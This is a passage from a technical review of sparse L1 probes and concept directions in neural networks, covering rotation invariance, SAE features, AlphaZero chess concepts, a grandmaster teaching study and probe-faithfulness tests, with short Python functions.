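Ng also proved a lower bound for rotation-invariant methods, whose predictions stay the same when one rotates all the training and test inputs together. Logistic regression with an L2 penalty is one of them, because rotating both the weights and the activations changes neither the scores nor the L2 norm of the weights. For any such method, there is a problem in which a single coordinate determines the label, yet the number of examples the method needs grows at least linearly with $m$. A rotation-invariant method treats a concept on one axis just like a concept in any other direction, so it can't take advantage of the label depending on only one coordinate.

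The ordinary support vector machine is also on Ng's list, despite its good record with many coordinates. Ng explains that its performance depends on the margin relative to the spread of the examples, and that irrelevant coordinates increase the spread without changing the margin. The list also includes the "L1 norm soft margin" version. Here "L1" refers to the sum of the slacks, and the penalty on the weights is still L2, so a paper that mentions an "L1" support vector machine may not contain a sparse direction.

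Ng's simulations used 100 training examples. With one relevant coordinate, the error with an L2 penalty approached 50% as the number of coordinates rose to 1,000, while the error with an L1 penalty stayed very low. The L1 penalty was also clearly better with three relevant coordinates, and when relevance halved from each coordinate to the next. All these problems are sparse in the coordinates Ng used. After a random rotation of the inputs, the L2 results would be the same, but the L1 fit would lose most of its advantage because nearly every coordinate would matter a little.

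Ng's guarantee also concerns prediction on new inputs, not whether the fit finds the right coordinates. If two coordinates carry almost the same signal, a fit that uses either one predicts about equally well.

Some common steps make a fit depend on the axes even without an L1 penalty. Standardising rescales each axis by a different amount, so an L2 fit on standardised activations isn't rotation-invariant with respect to the raw activations. Training a probe with Adam also makes the result depend on the axes.

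### Neurons and the residual stream

Whether the axes mean anything depends on where in the network the activation comes from. Most language models have attention components, which move information between tokens, and MLPs, which are small networks that process each token separately. Each component reads from a running sum called the residual stream and adds its output to that sum.

An MLP applies a nonlinear function to each neuron's value separately. Rotating the values before that step would change the result, so the neurons are a special set of axes. Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) argue in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* that features are therefore more likely to line up with single neurons. The residual stream has no such step. Apart from details of normalisation, one could rotate the whole stream, adjust every matrix that reads from it or writes to it, and get a network with identical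 outputs. Gurnee and colleagues see no reason to expect sparsity there, except through quirks of training. Adam might be one such quirk, since it updates each coordinate separately. Many probes and steering vectors for language models nevertheless use the residual stream, where the assumption behind an L1 penalty has the weakest support.

Even neurons often don't correspond to single concepts, because a layer with more features than neurons has to spread features over several neurons. Gurnee and colleagues looked for this, called superposition, in seven Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They found three neurons in one layer that respond to "social security". Each also responds to many unrelated phrases, but the sum of their activations separates "social security" almost perfectly from the other phrases. They also found single neurons that respond almost only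 to French text. Setting one of these to zero in the smallest model raised its prediction loss on French by 8% and barely changed its loss on other languages.

Some concepts were not sparse. A probe for telling true statements from false ones kept getting more accurate until it used about 1,024 neurons, where it reached 90% accuracy in the best layer. An L1 margin fit to 200 pairs, which needs at most 200 non-zero weights, would leave out most of those neurons.

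We can test this assumption directly by comparing the network's own axes with random ones. For compound words such as "social security", Gurnee and colleagues ranked single neurons by F1 score, which combines the share of detections that are correct with the share of positives detected. They did the same for single coordinates after multiplying the activations by a random matrix. The best 50 neurons scored higher than the best 50 random coordinates, so the neuron axes carried meaning. The following function makes a similar comparison for the sparse margin fit, using `fit`, `choose_C` and `pair_ordering` from above.

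```python
def rotation_check(D_train, D_val, D_test, repeats=20, seed=0):
    rng = np.random.default_rng(seed)
    m = D_train.shape[1]
    def score(Q):                           # new coordinates: Q times old
        A, V, T = D_train @ Q.T, D_val @ Q.T, D_test @ Q.T
        return pair_ordering(fit(A, choose_C(A, V))[0], T)
    rotated = []
    for _ in range(repeats):
        Q = np.linalg.qr(rng.standard_normal((m, m)))[0]
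        rotated.append(score(Q))
    return score(np.eye(m)), rotated
```

If the first number is well above those for the rotated data, the L1 penalty is benefiting from the layer's own axes. If it falls among them, even a small support has no particular meaning. The function chooses $C$ again for every rotation because rotating the data changes how large the weights must be to reach a given margin. For layers with more than a few thousand coordinates, it is more practical to rotate only a random subset of the coordinates.

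### How well sparse probes do

Most experiments on sparsity in language models use k-sparse probes, which are linear classifiers with at most $k$ non-zero weights. Finding the best $k$ coordinates is hard because there are so many combinations. For example, 4,096 neurons give more than 11 billion sets of three. Gurnee and colleagues used an algorithm that provably finds the best set when $k$ is small, but quicker rules are more common. One rule takes the $k$ coordinates with the largest differences in means. Another fits a probe with an L1 penalty to all coordinates and takes the $k$ with the largest weights. With either rule, a new logistic regression on those $k$ coordinates determines the final weights, so the L1 penalty only selects coordinates and doesn't shrink the weights of the finished probe.

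*From Isolation to Entanglement* (Mueller, Lee et al., 2025) compared these two rules on the smallest Pythia model and Gemma-2-2B, using sentences labelled for voice, tense, sentiment and subject area. Selection by L1 logistic regression worked better at small $k$, but the difference in means generally overtook it between $k = 5$ and $k = 10$. The final fit is the same for both, so any difference in performance comes from the selection rule.

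A plausible explanation is that the L1 fit considers coordinates jointly. If two neurons carry the same signal, it tends to select only one, which helps when only three can be selected. The weights it gives lower-ranked neurons are small and depend more on accidents of the training sample, while a large difference in means is still good evidence that a neuron responds to the concept. The result favours an L1 penalty for finding a handful of neurons, but not for finding all the relevant ones. Gurnee and colleagues also warn that a search for the sparsest classifier can miss important neurons that are redundant in the data, and suggest removing the selected neurons and searching again.

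*A Mechanistic Study of AI-Text Detection Neurons in Frozen BERT* (2026) provides evidence of such redundancy. It looks for neurons in the language model BERT that distinguish AI-written from human text, selecting them with an L1 penalty and, separately, by how well each neuron performs alone. For text from four of the AI generators, the L1 penalty selected 58 to 74 neurons, and the other method selected 238 to 784. Keeping only the L1 neurons, with all others fixed at their averages, lowered a probe's performance by 0.03 to 0.11 percentage points, compared with 0.52 to 6.90 points for the larger sets.

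The paper concludes that the two rules select largely different neurons, because their Jaccard overlap (the number of shared neurons divided by the number in at least one set) is only 0.05 to 0.19. For these four generators, much of the low overlap comes from the unequal set sizes. Even if the larger set contains the whole smaller set, the overlap can't exceed 0.25 when the sizes differ by a factor of 4, or 0.08 when they differ by a factor of 13. Text from GPT-2 is the better test because both rules selected about 85 neurons for it, and an overlap of at most 0.19 means they shared fewer than a third. An L1 support of 85 neurons is therefore one workable set among several, and refitting on repeated samples of the data can show which neurons recur.

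Sparsity has reduced accuracy more in vision networks. In *Attributing Learned Concepts in Neural Networks to Training Data*, Konz, Godfrey and colleagues (2023) trained probes on ResNet-18, a small image classifier, to detect snakes and transitions between fine and coarse texture. To make sparse probes, they set all but the $k$ largest weights to zero halfway through training, then trained only those $k$ weights. The sparse probes detected both concepts to some extent, but "not nearly to the degree" of the dense ones. The training images that most influenced the sparse snake probes had a honeycomb texture resembling snake scales, so these probes may have been detecting only part of the concept.

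This is fairly weak evidence against an L1 penalty. Cutting off small weights is cruder than an L1 fit, because a dense probe can spread a strong signal over many similar coordinates, each with a weight small enough to be cut. Konz and colleagues also studied only two concepts, and the texture concept had 20 validation images.

A probe that needs several neurons doesn't prove superposition either. Gurnee and colleagues found separate neurons for different kinds of athlete, so a probe for "athlete" would need several of them even though each has a clear meaning. In that case the individual weights are informative, whereas in superposition only the weighted sum is.

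### Why a sparse steering mask is a different result

Recent work on steering reports that changing a small share of the residual stream's coordinates is enough to change a model's behaviour. In *Causal Activation Steering via Sparse Mediation*, Doan, Le and Nguyen (2026) train a steering vector together with a mask that sets some of its coordinates to zero. They train on pairs of responses to the same question, so that adding the vector makes the preferred response more likely and subtracting the vector makes it less likely. An L1 penalty pushes the mask's entries towards zero.

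According to the paper, masked vectors keep 97 to 100% of the dense vector's effectiveness with 10 to 30% of the coordinates. On a scale from 1 to 4, the model scored 2.86 to 2.87 for power-seeking with the masked vectors and 2.94 with the dense vector. For wealth-seeking, it scored 3.96 with the masked vectors and 3.98 with the dense vector. The percentages are ratios of these scores, which include the model's score without steering, so they overstate how much of the steering effect the masked vectors preserve.

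Training didn't always reach the target of 10 to 30% of coordinates in use. For power-seeking, Doan and colleagues set targets of 70, 80 and 90% zeros and got 66, 68 and 68%, which left about a third of the coordinates in use each time. For hallucination and for resisting jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training), 43 to 45% stayed in use.

In one analysis, a mask with 1,092 of Llama-2-7b's 4,096 coordinates captured 94.3% of the change that steering at layer 15 caused at layer 16, compared with 51.2% for a random set of the same size. Doan and colleagues take this as evidence that the mask identifies the coordinates that transmit the behaviour. But the residual stream is a running sum, so whatever steering adds at layer 15 is still in the same coordinates at layer 16, and some of the change would be concentrated in the mask however it had been chosen. A better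 control would train the vector within a fixed random mask of the same size and compare the resulting behaviour.

Even if the mask found the right coordinates for steering, an L1 fit to activation pairs might not find them, for two reasons. First, the mask depends on how the later layers respond to an edit, while an L1 fit uses only the differences between activations. Second, the number of pairs limits how many coordinates an L1 margin fit can give nonzero weight. With the 642 training pairs for power-seeking, the fit can't cover a mask of 1,092 coordinates.

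### L1 probes on SAE features

If the layer's own coordinates don't suit an L1 penalty, one can replace them. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a network trained to rewrite activations as combinations of a few features from a large learned dictionary. In its simplest form, as Mueller and colleagues describe it, feature $j$ has the value

$$f_j(a) = \max(0,\; e_j \cdot a + b_j),$$

and the SAE reconstructs the activation as $\sum_j f_j(a)\,g_j$ plus a constant. The vector $e_j$ reads the feature from the activation and $g_j$ writes it back. Only a small number of features are active for any one input, and the hope is that each stands for something a person would recognise. A concept would then need few features even if it involves thousands of residual-stream coordinates.

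The fit is the same as before, with feature values in place of coordinates. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) uses a pooled logistic loss with an L1 penalty, and a paired fit works equally well with the differences $f(a^{+}) - f(a^{-})$. One has to compute the features before subtracting. If $e_j \cdot a$ is 4 for the positive and 3.5 for the negative, and $b_j$ is −1, the feature values are 3 and 2.5, a difference of 0.5. Encoding the difference vector instead gives $\max(0,\, 0.5 - 1) = 0$.

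How to map the fitted weights $\beta_j$ back to activation space depends on the purpose. Detection only requires the score $\sum_j \beta_j f_j(a)$. No single direction in activation space is equivalent to this score, because a feature contributes nothing when it is inactive. Near a given activation, the score changes along the sum of $\beta_j e_j$ over the features active there.

A common choice of steering vector is $\sum_j \beta_j g_j$, which uses the probe's weight on each feature as the amount to raise it. But scaling a feature up makes its displacement larger and its weight smaller. Suppose two features have standard deviations of 5 and 0.25 and get equal weights after standardising, so that their raw weights are 0.2 and 4, and suppose the concept raises their averages by 8 and 0.4. Steering with the probe's weights then mostly raises the second feature, although the concept mostly raises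 the first. If $g_1$ and $g_2$ have equal length and are at right angles, the steering vector is 84 degrees away from the one given by the average changes. It seems more sensible to use the probe to choose the features and then weight each $g_j$ by that feature's difference in means.

SAE features appear to suit an L1 penalty better than raw coordinates. Mueller and colleagues trained k-sparse probes on Gemma-2-2B. For most types of SAE, the probes on SAE features levelled off at around 10 features and came close to a dense probe on the full activation, while probes on residual-stream coordinates needed more. With the simplest type of SAE, performance was still rising between 10 and 50 features. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) found that performance rose with the number of features $k$ on almost all its datasets, usually smoothly, so a single feature seldom captures a whole concept.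 SAEs with more active features per input also gave better probes, but dictionary size hardly mattered.

SAE features haven't beaten ordinary probes at detecting concepts. Mueller and colleagues compared the single best feature for each concept with a logistic probe on the activations, and the probe was substantially better unless two concepts almost always occurred together in the training data. They recommend supervised methods when the concept is known in advance. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) confirmed the gap on artificial activations, where the true features are known. Logistic probes reached an average F1 of 0.974, while the best SAE reached about 0.88. The paper attributes the gap to current SAE designs, since artificial data rule out noisy labels. The probes did have an advantage, because they were trained on labels for the exact features they had to detect.

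The learned dictionary may also be little better than a random one. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) observed that an SAE's loss levels off early in training, while the vectors $g_j$ are still close to their random starting values. It therefore proposes comparing trained SAEs with versions whose feature vectors stay fixed at random values, including on sparse probing. Like the rotation check above, this comparison tests whether a small support depends on the particular axes.

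With tens of thousands of features and a few hundred examples, an L1 probe will also select some features by chance. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* addresses this with knockoffs, which are artificial copies of the features with the same correlations but no link of their own to the label. The L1 probe is fitted to originals and copies together, and each feature's statistic $W_j$ is the absolute weight of the original minus that of its copy. For features selected by chance, the larger weight should fall on the copy as often as on the original. The number of features with $W_j \le -t$ therefore estimates how many of those with $W_j \ge t$ are false. If 40 features have $W_j \ge t$ and 3 have $W_j \le -t$, the estimated false share is $(1 + 3)/40 = 10\%$. The guarantee on the false share requires copies that closely match the features' joint distribution, which is difficult when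 most values are zero.

Most of these comparisons change both the coordinates and the sparsity, because they compare a few SAE features with a dense probe on raw activations. Two more fits would separate the two effects: a probe with an L2 penalty on all the SAE features, and one with an L1 penalty on the raw activations. The first would measure how much information the SAE loses, and the second how much sparsity reduces performance without the SAE. A benchmark described in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) already fits L1 logistic probes to SAE features on 113 datasets, so most of the data needed exist.

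## Sparse margin vectors in use: chess concepts in AlphaZero

Schut and colleagues' work on AlphaZero is the fullest published use of sparse margin vectors. They first checked the method by fitting vectors for concepts that chess players already know, then searched for concepts that players don't know. Their printed optimisation problem has no margin, as explained earlier, so the results below come from a variant they don't state.

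### Static and dynamic concepts

AlphaZero combines a network with a search. For each position, the network outputs a policy, which gives a probability for each legal move, and a value from −1 (the player to move loses) to 1 (the player to move wins). The search uses both to explore a tree of possible continuations, visiting promising moves more often.

A static concept is present or absent in a single position. Schut and colleagues built the simplest examples from grandmaster games. For each type of piece except the king, they took 100 positions that contain the piece and made 100 counterparts by removing it. They took harder examples from Stockfish, a chess program that scores features of a position such as king safety or mobility (how freely the pieces can move). Out of 30,000 positions, they used the 5% with the highest score on a feature as positives and the rest as negatives.

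A dynamic concept appears over a sequence of moves. The positive example is the line of play that AlphaZero chooses, the negative is an inferior line from the same search tree, and the fit compares the two at each depth, up to a depth of 5 or 10. A line counts as inferior if its value is at least 0.20 lower or its visit count is lower by at least 10% of the most visited move's count. For puzzles on 14 strategic themes, such as open files or knight outposts, Schut and colleagues required both gaps. These thresholds exclude pairs of lines that AlphaZero rated almost equally, since its choice between them may be arbitrary.

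The network's input represents the board from the viewpoint of the player to move, so for concepts that concern only one player, the fit uses every second position. Because the pairs are selected by value, a direction that only tracks how good that player's position is would order most of them correctly, whatever the theme. Scoring each theme's vector on the pairs of other themes would reveal this, but Schut and colleagues report no such test. They did find a great deal of overlap in a later analysis of both human and AlphaZero concepts, where they dropped 580 of 1,371 concepts to remove scores with correlations above 0.99. Some of that overlap may come from closely related openings.

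### Ordering held-out pairs

Schut and colleagues fitted each vector on 80% of the data and measured the share of constraints it satisfied on the other 20%. Layer 19 is the last layer of the network's main body, layers 20 and 21 lead to the value output, and layer 23 leads to the policy output.

| Concepts | Layer 19 (16,384 coordinates) | Layer 20 (64) | Layer 21 (256) | Layer 23 (16,384) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
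| Pieces | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| Stockfish features | 0.76 | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.77 |
| Strategic themes | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| Openings | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

These figures are the percentages of held-out pairs ordered correctly, not classification accuracies. Suppose the scores of positives and negatives follow normal distributions with the same spread. If a random positive outscores a random negative 76% of the time, the best threshold classifies only about 69% of a balanced set correctly. On the Stockfish data, where 5% of positions are positives, a classifier that always answers "absent" would be right 95% of the time without detecting any positives.

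It is also unclear which pairs the 0.99 figure for pieces refers to. The general formula compares every positive with every negative, but the description of the piece data matches each position with its edited copy. If the test used only matched pairs, 0.99 means that removing a bishop almost never raises the bishop score. A bishop detector must also separate positions with a bishop from unrelated positions without one.

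The constraints count ties as successes. The activations in these layers have passed through a function that replaces negative numbers with zero, so both members of a pair can be zero on every coordinate that a sparse vector uses. Such a pair is tied and counts as correctly ordered. Schut and colleagues don't report how many ties there were. Counting each tie as half a success, as in the code above, would remove the problem.

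Removing a bishop also leaves one side with less material and usually a worse position. The material difference occurs in every pair, so the fitted vector may partly represent having an extra piece. Schut and colleagues speculate that the value layers might encode bishops and knights together. One could check this by testing the bishop vector on pairs in which a knight has been removed instead.

The Stockfish features vary widely around their average. At layer 19, features of one player, such as White's mobility, average 0.84, while differences between White and Black average only 0.65. Even the difference in material, which AlphaZero almost certainly needs, reaches only 0.6 to 0.8. The most likely explanation is that the viewpoint changes with the player to move. A lead for White belongs to the player to move when it is White's turn and to the opponent when it is Black's, so one direction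 can't represent it in both cases. The same problem arose with black and white stones in the Othello network described earlier.

Some of the low figures probably come from faulty labels. Six of the 96 features, including all three endgame versions of "space", have identical results of 0.3, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3 at the four layers. This would happen if Stockfish gave every position the same score on these features, because the "top 5%" would then be the same arbitrary set each time. Three other features score 0.0 at layer 19, although a random direction would order about half of the pairs correctly. Without these nine features, the average at layer 19 rises from 0.76 to 0.82.

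The strategic themes have the opposite discrepancy. Their average at layer 19 is 0.92 in the summary but 0.99 when calculated from the breakdown by theme, where twelve themes have 1.0 and two have 0.9. Rounding can't explain the difference.

The method needs few examples. Schut and colleagues often got close to the full-data result with 10 data points for pieces, and with 10 or 25 for strategic themes. Ten pairs always allow a solution with at most ten non-zero weights, as shown earlier. If the fitted vectors were that sparse, either a handful of the 16,384 coordinates respond to a piece wherever it stands, or many of the held-out pairs were ties. Someone repeating the experiment could tell which by listing the non-zero coordinates and the ties.

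### Amplifying a vector

To test whether AlphaZero makes use of a concept, Schut and colleagues edited the activation $a$ while the network was choosing a move:

$$\tilde a = (1-\alpha)\,a + \alpha\beta\,\frac{\|a\|_2}{\|v\|_2}\,v.$$

Schut and colleagues then counted how often the policy's top move was among the accepted solutions to the puzzles for that theme. Amplification could raise this share, and the vectors that ordered held-out pairs most accurately gave the largest improvement. They conclude that accuracy in ordering held-out pairs is a good indicator of whether a vector captures its concept's meaning.

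This conclusion is less secure because the edit mostly shrinks the activation. The value $\beta = 0.01$ was chosen by validation. With $\alpha = 0.5$, the formula halves the activation and adds a vector only 0.5% as long as the original, which turns the activation by at most 0.6 degrees. Shrinking an activation can change the chosen move by itself, because the later layers add constants that don't shrink with it. Larger values of $\beta$ didn't help. At layer 23, the validation score was 59.4 for $\beta = 0.01$, 58.6 for $\beta = 0.1$ and 40.3 for $\beta = 2$.

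The link with held-out ordering is harder to attribute to shrinkage, since shrinkage affects good and bad vectors alike. But vectors of different quality can belong to different themes, and some themes may have more puzzles that AlphaZero happens to solve after a small disturbance. Schut and colleagues do not report results for a random direction with the same $\alpha$ and $\beta$, which would have been the natural comparison for this experiment.

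### Searching for new concepts

*How Machine Learning Models Encode Knowledge* (Schut, 2025) describes a search for a concept in each of 3,974 chess positions. The positions came from 1,308 games that AlphaZero played against itself from varied openings. They were the ones where the final network and an earlier version, 75 points weaker on the Elo rating scale, preferred different moves. AlphaZero learned to handle these positions late in training, when it was already stronger than any human.

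Each candidate vector comes from the search tree of a single position. The lines run to depth 10, and inferior lines branch off at up to six points, so the fit has at most about 60 constraints for 16,384 coordinates. With so few constraints, it almost always has a solution, whether or not there is a concept to find. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that many candidates may represent known concepts or apply only to one position. Selecting among them therefore depends on two filters.

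The first filter is teachability. For each vector, they searched 30,000 positions from AlphaZero's games for "prototypes", in which the preferred line scores at least as high as an inferior one at every depth. The student was the latest saved version of AlphaZero that agreed with the final network's favourite move on fewer than 20% of the prototypes. They trained it to imitate the final network's policy on some of the prototypes and tested how well it agreed with that network on others.

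In the examples that Schut and colleagues show, 50 passes through a small set of prototypes brought the student to a level of agreement that ordinary training reaches only after 10,000 to 250,000 iterations. Students trained on random positions improved much less. However, the students trained on prototypes also did better when both groups were tested on random positions, which have no particular connection with the concept, so part of the benefit seems to be that prototypes are good training material in general. A fairer comparison would train one student on each concept and test every student on all the concepts. If the vectors represent distinct concepts, each student should improve most on the concept it was trained on.

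This step removed 97.6% of the candidates. Schut and colleagues attribute the cut to the requirement that the student agree with the teacher less than 20% of the time, and they give no minimum improvement for a concept. The figure therefore mostly reflects whether a capable earlier network already handled the vectors' prototypes, rather than the share of vectors that proved unteachable.

The second filter, novelty, compares AlphaZero's games with human ones. Schut and colleagues collected activations for 17,184 positions from each source and computed basis vectors for each collection. They kept a concept if AlphaZero's basis vectors reconstructed it with a smaller error than the human ones for every number of basis vectors they tried. This removed 27.1% of the remaining candidates. Of every 1,000 original vectors, 24 passed the first filter and 17 or 18 passed both.

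The novelty test is biased towards passing, because the vectors were fitted to positions from AlphaZero's games. Even a vector for an ordinary concept might be easier to reconstruct from the games it was fitted to. Running the same test on vectors for known concepts, fitted once to human games and once to AlphaZero's, would measure this effect. Grandmasters also understand many ideas that they seldom get to use, so their games don't show everything they know.

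### The four grandmasters

The last test had four human participants, Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave, whose results are anonymous. Each studied three or four concepts, which differed between players. They first tried to solve four puzzles per concept, then saw AlphaZero's preferred lines for those puzzles, and finally tried four new puzzles per concept. A solution counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move, unless the player's comments gave the wrong reasoning for it.

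In one typical puzzle, most players would continue a kingside attack by capturing a pawn with the rook. AlphaZero instead retreats its queen and regroups on the other side of the board, which is the only way to keep its advantage. Nobody told the players what the concepts were, and Schut and colleagues admit that the concepts are hard to put into words without oversimplifying.

| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
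|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 16 |

The four players gained between 6 and 42 percentage points. (The journal prints 7 of 15 for the fourth player, but 7 of 16 matches both its stated gain of 6 points and the preprint.) Altogether, they solved 13 of 52 puzzles before the lesson and 24 of 52 after it. Results improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two.

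Schut and colleagues report a statistically significant average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12. That standard error looks too small. Scores change by whole puzzles, and they rose for eight concepts, stayed the same for three and fell for two, for a total gain of 11. The least spread-out changes that fit these figures are five gains of two, three gains of one and two losses of one. The usual formula gives a standard error of 0.32 for that set and more for any other. A t-test then gives a p-value of at least about 0.02. A sign test, which uses only the eight rises and two falls and ignores their size, gives 0.11. Both tests treat the concepts as independent, although each player worked on three or four of them.

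Even a reliable gain would have several possible causes. The final puzzles may have been easier, since puzzles were randomly assigned to phases and each concept had only four per phase. The players may also have learned something general, such as to distrust the natural move in this kind of study. Schut and colleagues mention this possibility, and Schut acknowledges in the thesis that the study had no baseline on concepts the players hadn't seen. She replies that the participants were already used to working with chess engines, and that learning to look for an engine's patterns would itself be useful. Her point about usefulness is fair, but it doesn't establish whether the players learned the particular concepts in the vectors.

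Four of the world's best players agreed with AlphaZero more often after seeing its analysis of related positions, but the study can't show that the sparse vectors were needed to select those positions. That would require a comparison with puzzles chosen another way, for instance using random vectors that pass the same quality checks. A few final puzzles on untaught concepts would have helped test whether the improvement was specific to the taught concepts, and would have taken perhaps an hour per player. The journal article's summary fairly describes the study as "preliminary" and the result as a proof of concept.

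### Other probes of chess networks

McGrath and colleagues had earlier fitted L1-penalised probes to AlphaZero's activations. The probes predicted many human concepts accurately, although AlphaZero was not trained on human games. Many of these concepts became predictable around the time in training when AlphaZero's knowledge of openings developed rapidly. Hammersborg and Strümke (2022) fitted L1-penalised probes to networks that play chess on smaller boards.

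These studies don't show whether a margin fit to pairs works better than a pooled probe, even though all of them use an L1 penalty. The closest comparison is in AlphaZero, because Schut and colleagues took their Stockfish features from the earlier work by McGrath and colleagues. But McGrath and colleagues fitted their probes with squared error to predict a feature's numerical value, whereas Schut and colleagues labelled positions by whether the value was in the top 5% and measured how often a positive outscored a negative.

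Pair-ordering accuracy and variance explained are on very different scales. If a feature and a probe's predictions are jointly normal and the probe explains only a quarter of the feature's variance, it will still order about 80% of pairs correctly when one position comes from the top 5% and the other from the rest. An ordering accuracy of 0.76 may therefore go with a rather poor prediction of the feature's value. This conversion doesn't work for matched pairs, which differ only in the concept, or when many pairs are tied.

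The small-board probes also differ in the network and the positions, so their scores can't settle the question either. The accuracies that Lomasov and colleagues report can't settle it because both their network and their loss are different.

The evaluation in Schut's chapter on chess covers held-out ordering, amplification and the number of examples for the sparse vectors, but doesn't compare them with a logistic probe on the same pairs, which would be the most direct baseline. The piece data, with 100 positions and their edited copies, would be a good place to start. One could fit the hinge and logistic losses, each with an L1 and an L2 penalty, to matched pairs and to pooled positions. These eight fits would take little computing, and scoring them all on the same held-out positions would separate the effects of the loss, the penalty and the pairing.

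## Testing whether a direction is faithful

A direction can order held-out pairs well and still represent something other than the intended concept, or represent the concept in a form that later layers don't use. Researchers can test what a direction represents by scoring inputs where the concept appears without the features that usually accompany it, or where those features appear without the concept. They can test whether the network responds to the direction by editing activations and measuring the change in output, as Schut and colleagues did when they amplified their chess vectors.

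### Probes that never saw the concept

Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues deliberately trained probes on data that lacked the target concept, and the probes still did well. For the concept "horse", they first trained a logistic probe on ResNet-50 image classifier activations from 50 photographs with horses and 50 without. They then ran this probe on more photographs without horses until it had misclassified 50 of them as horses. Finally, they trained a second probe to separate these 50 false positives from the original 50 negatives, so none of its training photographs contained a horse.

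They repeated this for 148 concepts. On new images, half of which contained the concept, the ordinary probes averaged 81% accuracy and the probes trained on mistakes averaged 74%. The mean cosine between a concept's two directions was 0.62. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues conclude that much of an ordinary probe's accuracy comes from things that merely accompany the concept, such as roads and vegetation for "car".

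The accuracy supports this conclusion better than the cosine does. Both probes use the same 50 negatives, which makes their directions similar whatever the positives are. Let $m_0$ be the mean of the shared negatives, and $m_1$ and $m_2$ the means of the two sets of positives. If the activations were only independent noise of equal size in many coordinates, the differences in means, $m_1 - m_0$ and $m_2 - m_0$, would have a cosine of about 0.5. Logistic probes with few examples in a large layer tend to lie close to the difference in means, so a cosine of 0.62 is weaker evidence than it looks. Shared negatives can't explain the 74% accuracy on new images, because noise would give 50%.

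The mistakes may not all come from backgrounds, however. A horse probe would likely classify a donkey as a horse, and the features that donkeys share with horses arguably belong to the concept. The experiment shows that a probe can do well without examples of the concept, but not how much of its accuracy comes from backgrounds and how much from lookalikes.

In a second test, the same group kept the object in each test image and replaced its background with a random image that didn't contain the concept. They also measured how much of the positive evidence for the concept came from the area the object covers.

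| Direction | Accuracy, original images | Accuracy, new backgrounds | Share of evidence from the object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic probe | 82.9% | 55.1% | 16% |
| Difference in means | 80.4% | 53.5% | 14% |
| Fitted to object outlines | 63.3% | 59.0% | 23% |

The logistic probe and the difference in means both fall to within about five points of chance. Some of the loss may occur because the cut-outs look unlike any training photograph. But the direction fitted to object outlines loses only four points, so the edited images still contain usable information.

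The difference in means does no better than the probe here, because the photographs aren't matched. If most horses stand in pastures, the average difference between photographs with and without horses includes pasture. Collecting more photographs of the same kind helps the probe but not the difference in means. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues explain that a single counterexample, such as a horse on a beach, can shift a classifier's boundary but hardly moves an average over 100 images.

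### Recovering the signal from classifier weights

Even with clean examples, a classifier's weights can point in a different direction from the change the concept makes, because some of them only cancel noise. In the earlier example with shared noise, the concept changed the activation by $(1, 0)$, but the logistic weights were proportional to $(5, -4)$.

Researchers who decode brain recordings encountered this problem earlier. Haufe and colleagues published a remedy in 2014, which *Real-time synthesis of imagined speech processes from minimally invasive recordings* uses to find the brain areas that contribute to a speech decoder. For a single direction $w$, their formula is

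$$\hat p = \frac{\Sigma_a\, w}{\operatorname{Var}(w \cdot a)},$$

where $\Sigma_a$ is the covariance matrix of all the activations, positives and negatives together. The result is called the signal pattern. Its coordinate $j$ is the slope one gets by regressing activation coordinate $j$ on the score, so it estimates how much that coordinate changes when the score rises by 1. A coordinate that only cancels noise has a slope near zero.

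In the shared-noise example, with equal numbers of positives and negatives,

$$\Sigma_a w = \begin{pmatrix} 5.25 & 4 \\ 4 & 5 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 5 \\ -4 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 10.25 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The variance of the score is 51.25, so the signal pattern is $(0.2, 0)$. The concept raises the score by 5, and five times the pattern is $(1, 0)$, which is the change the concept makes.

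Multiplying the ideal logistic weights from the earlier section, $\Sigma^{-1}(\mu^{+} - \mu^{-})$, by the covariance matrix always gives the difference in means, because the matrix cancels its inverse. For such a probe, one could have computed the difference in means directly, without fitting the probe. The formula is more useful for weights from a penalised fit, or when the weights are available but the labels aren't.

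We only need to compute the covariance between each coordinate and the score, as *Lifestyle and Transcriptional Signatures Associated with Ethnicity/Race-Related Variations in the Functional Connectome* does for measurements of brain connectivity. The full covariance matrix would have 268 million entries for an AlphaZero layer.

```python
def signal_pattern(A, w):                   # A: one activation per row
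    s = A @ w
    s = s - s.mean()
    return A.T @ s / (s @ s)
```

The signal pattern of a sparse margin fit is usually dense, because many coordinates outside the support vary with the score. The support therefore contains coordinates that are useful for reading the concept, but not necessarily the ones that the concept changes.

The covariance must also match the data used in the fit. In the shared-noise example, a fit to matched pairs already gives the correct direction, $(1, 0)$. Applying the formula with the covariance of single activations changes it to $(5.25, 4)$, which is 37 degrees off, because brightness varies between single activations but cancels within pairs. With the covariance of the difference vectors, the direction stays at $(1, 0)$. For a paired fit, the rows of `A` should therefore be difference vectors.

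### Artificial concepts with a known direction

Pahde and colleagues applied Haufe's argument to concept directions. They regress each activation coordinate on the concept label, which for two classes gives the difference in means, and call the result a pattern-CAV (concept activation vector). For the comparison described earlier, in which this direction was closer to the true one than a classifier's weights were, they inserted concepts into two image datasets. They added a timestamp to 1% of the melanoma images in a skin-cancer dataset and brightened 20% of the hand X-rays in one age group. A third dataset had computer-generated birds in ten classes, each defined by one body part, with all other parts chosen at random.

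Rescaling the coordinates brought the classifiers closer to the true direction, but the difference in means was still closer. According to Pahde and colleagues, the version published at ICLR in 2025 extends the experiments to five network families.

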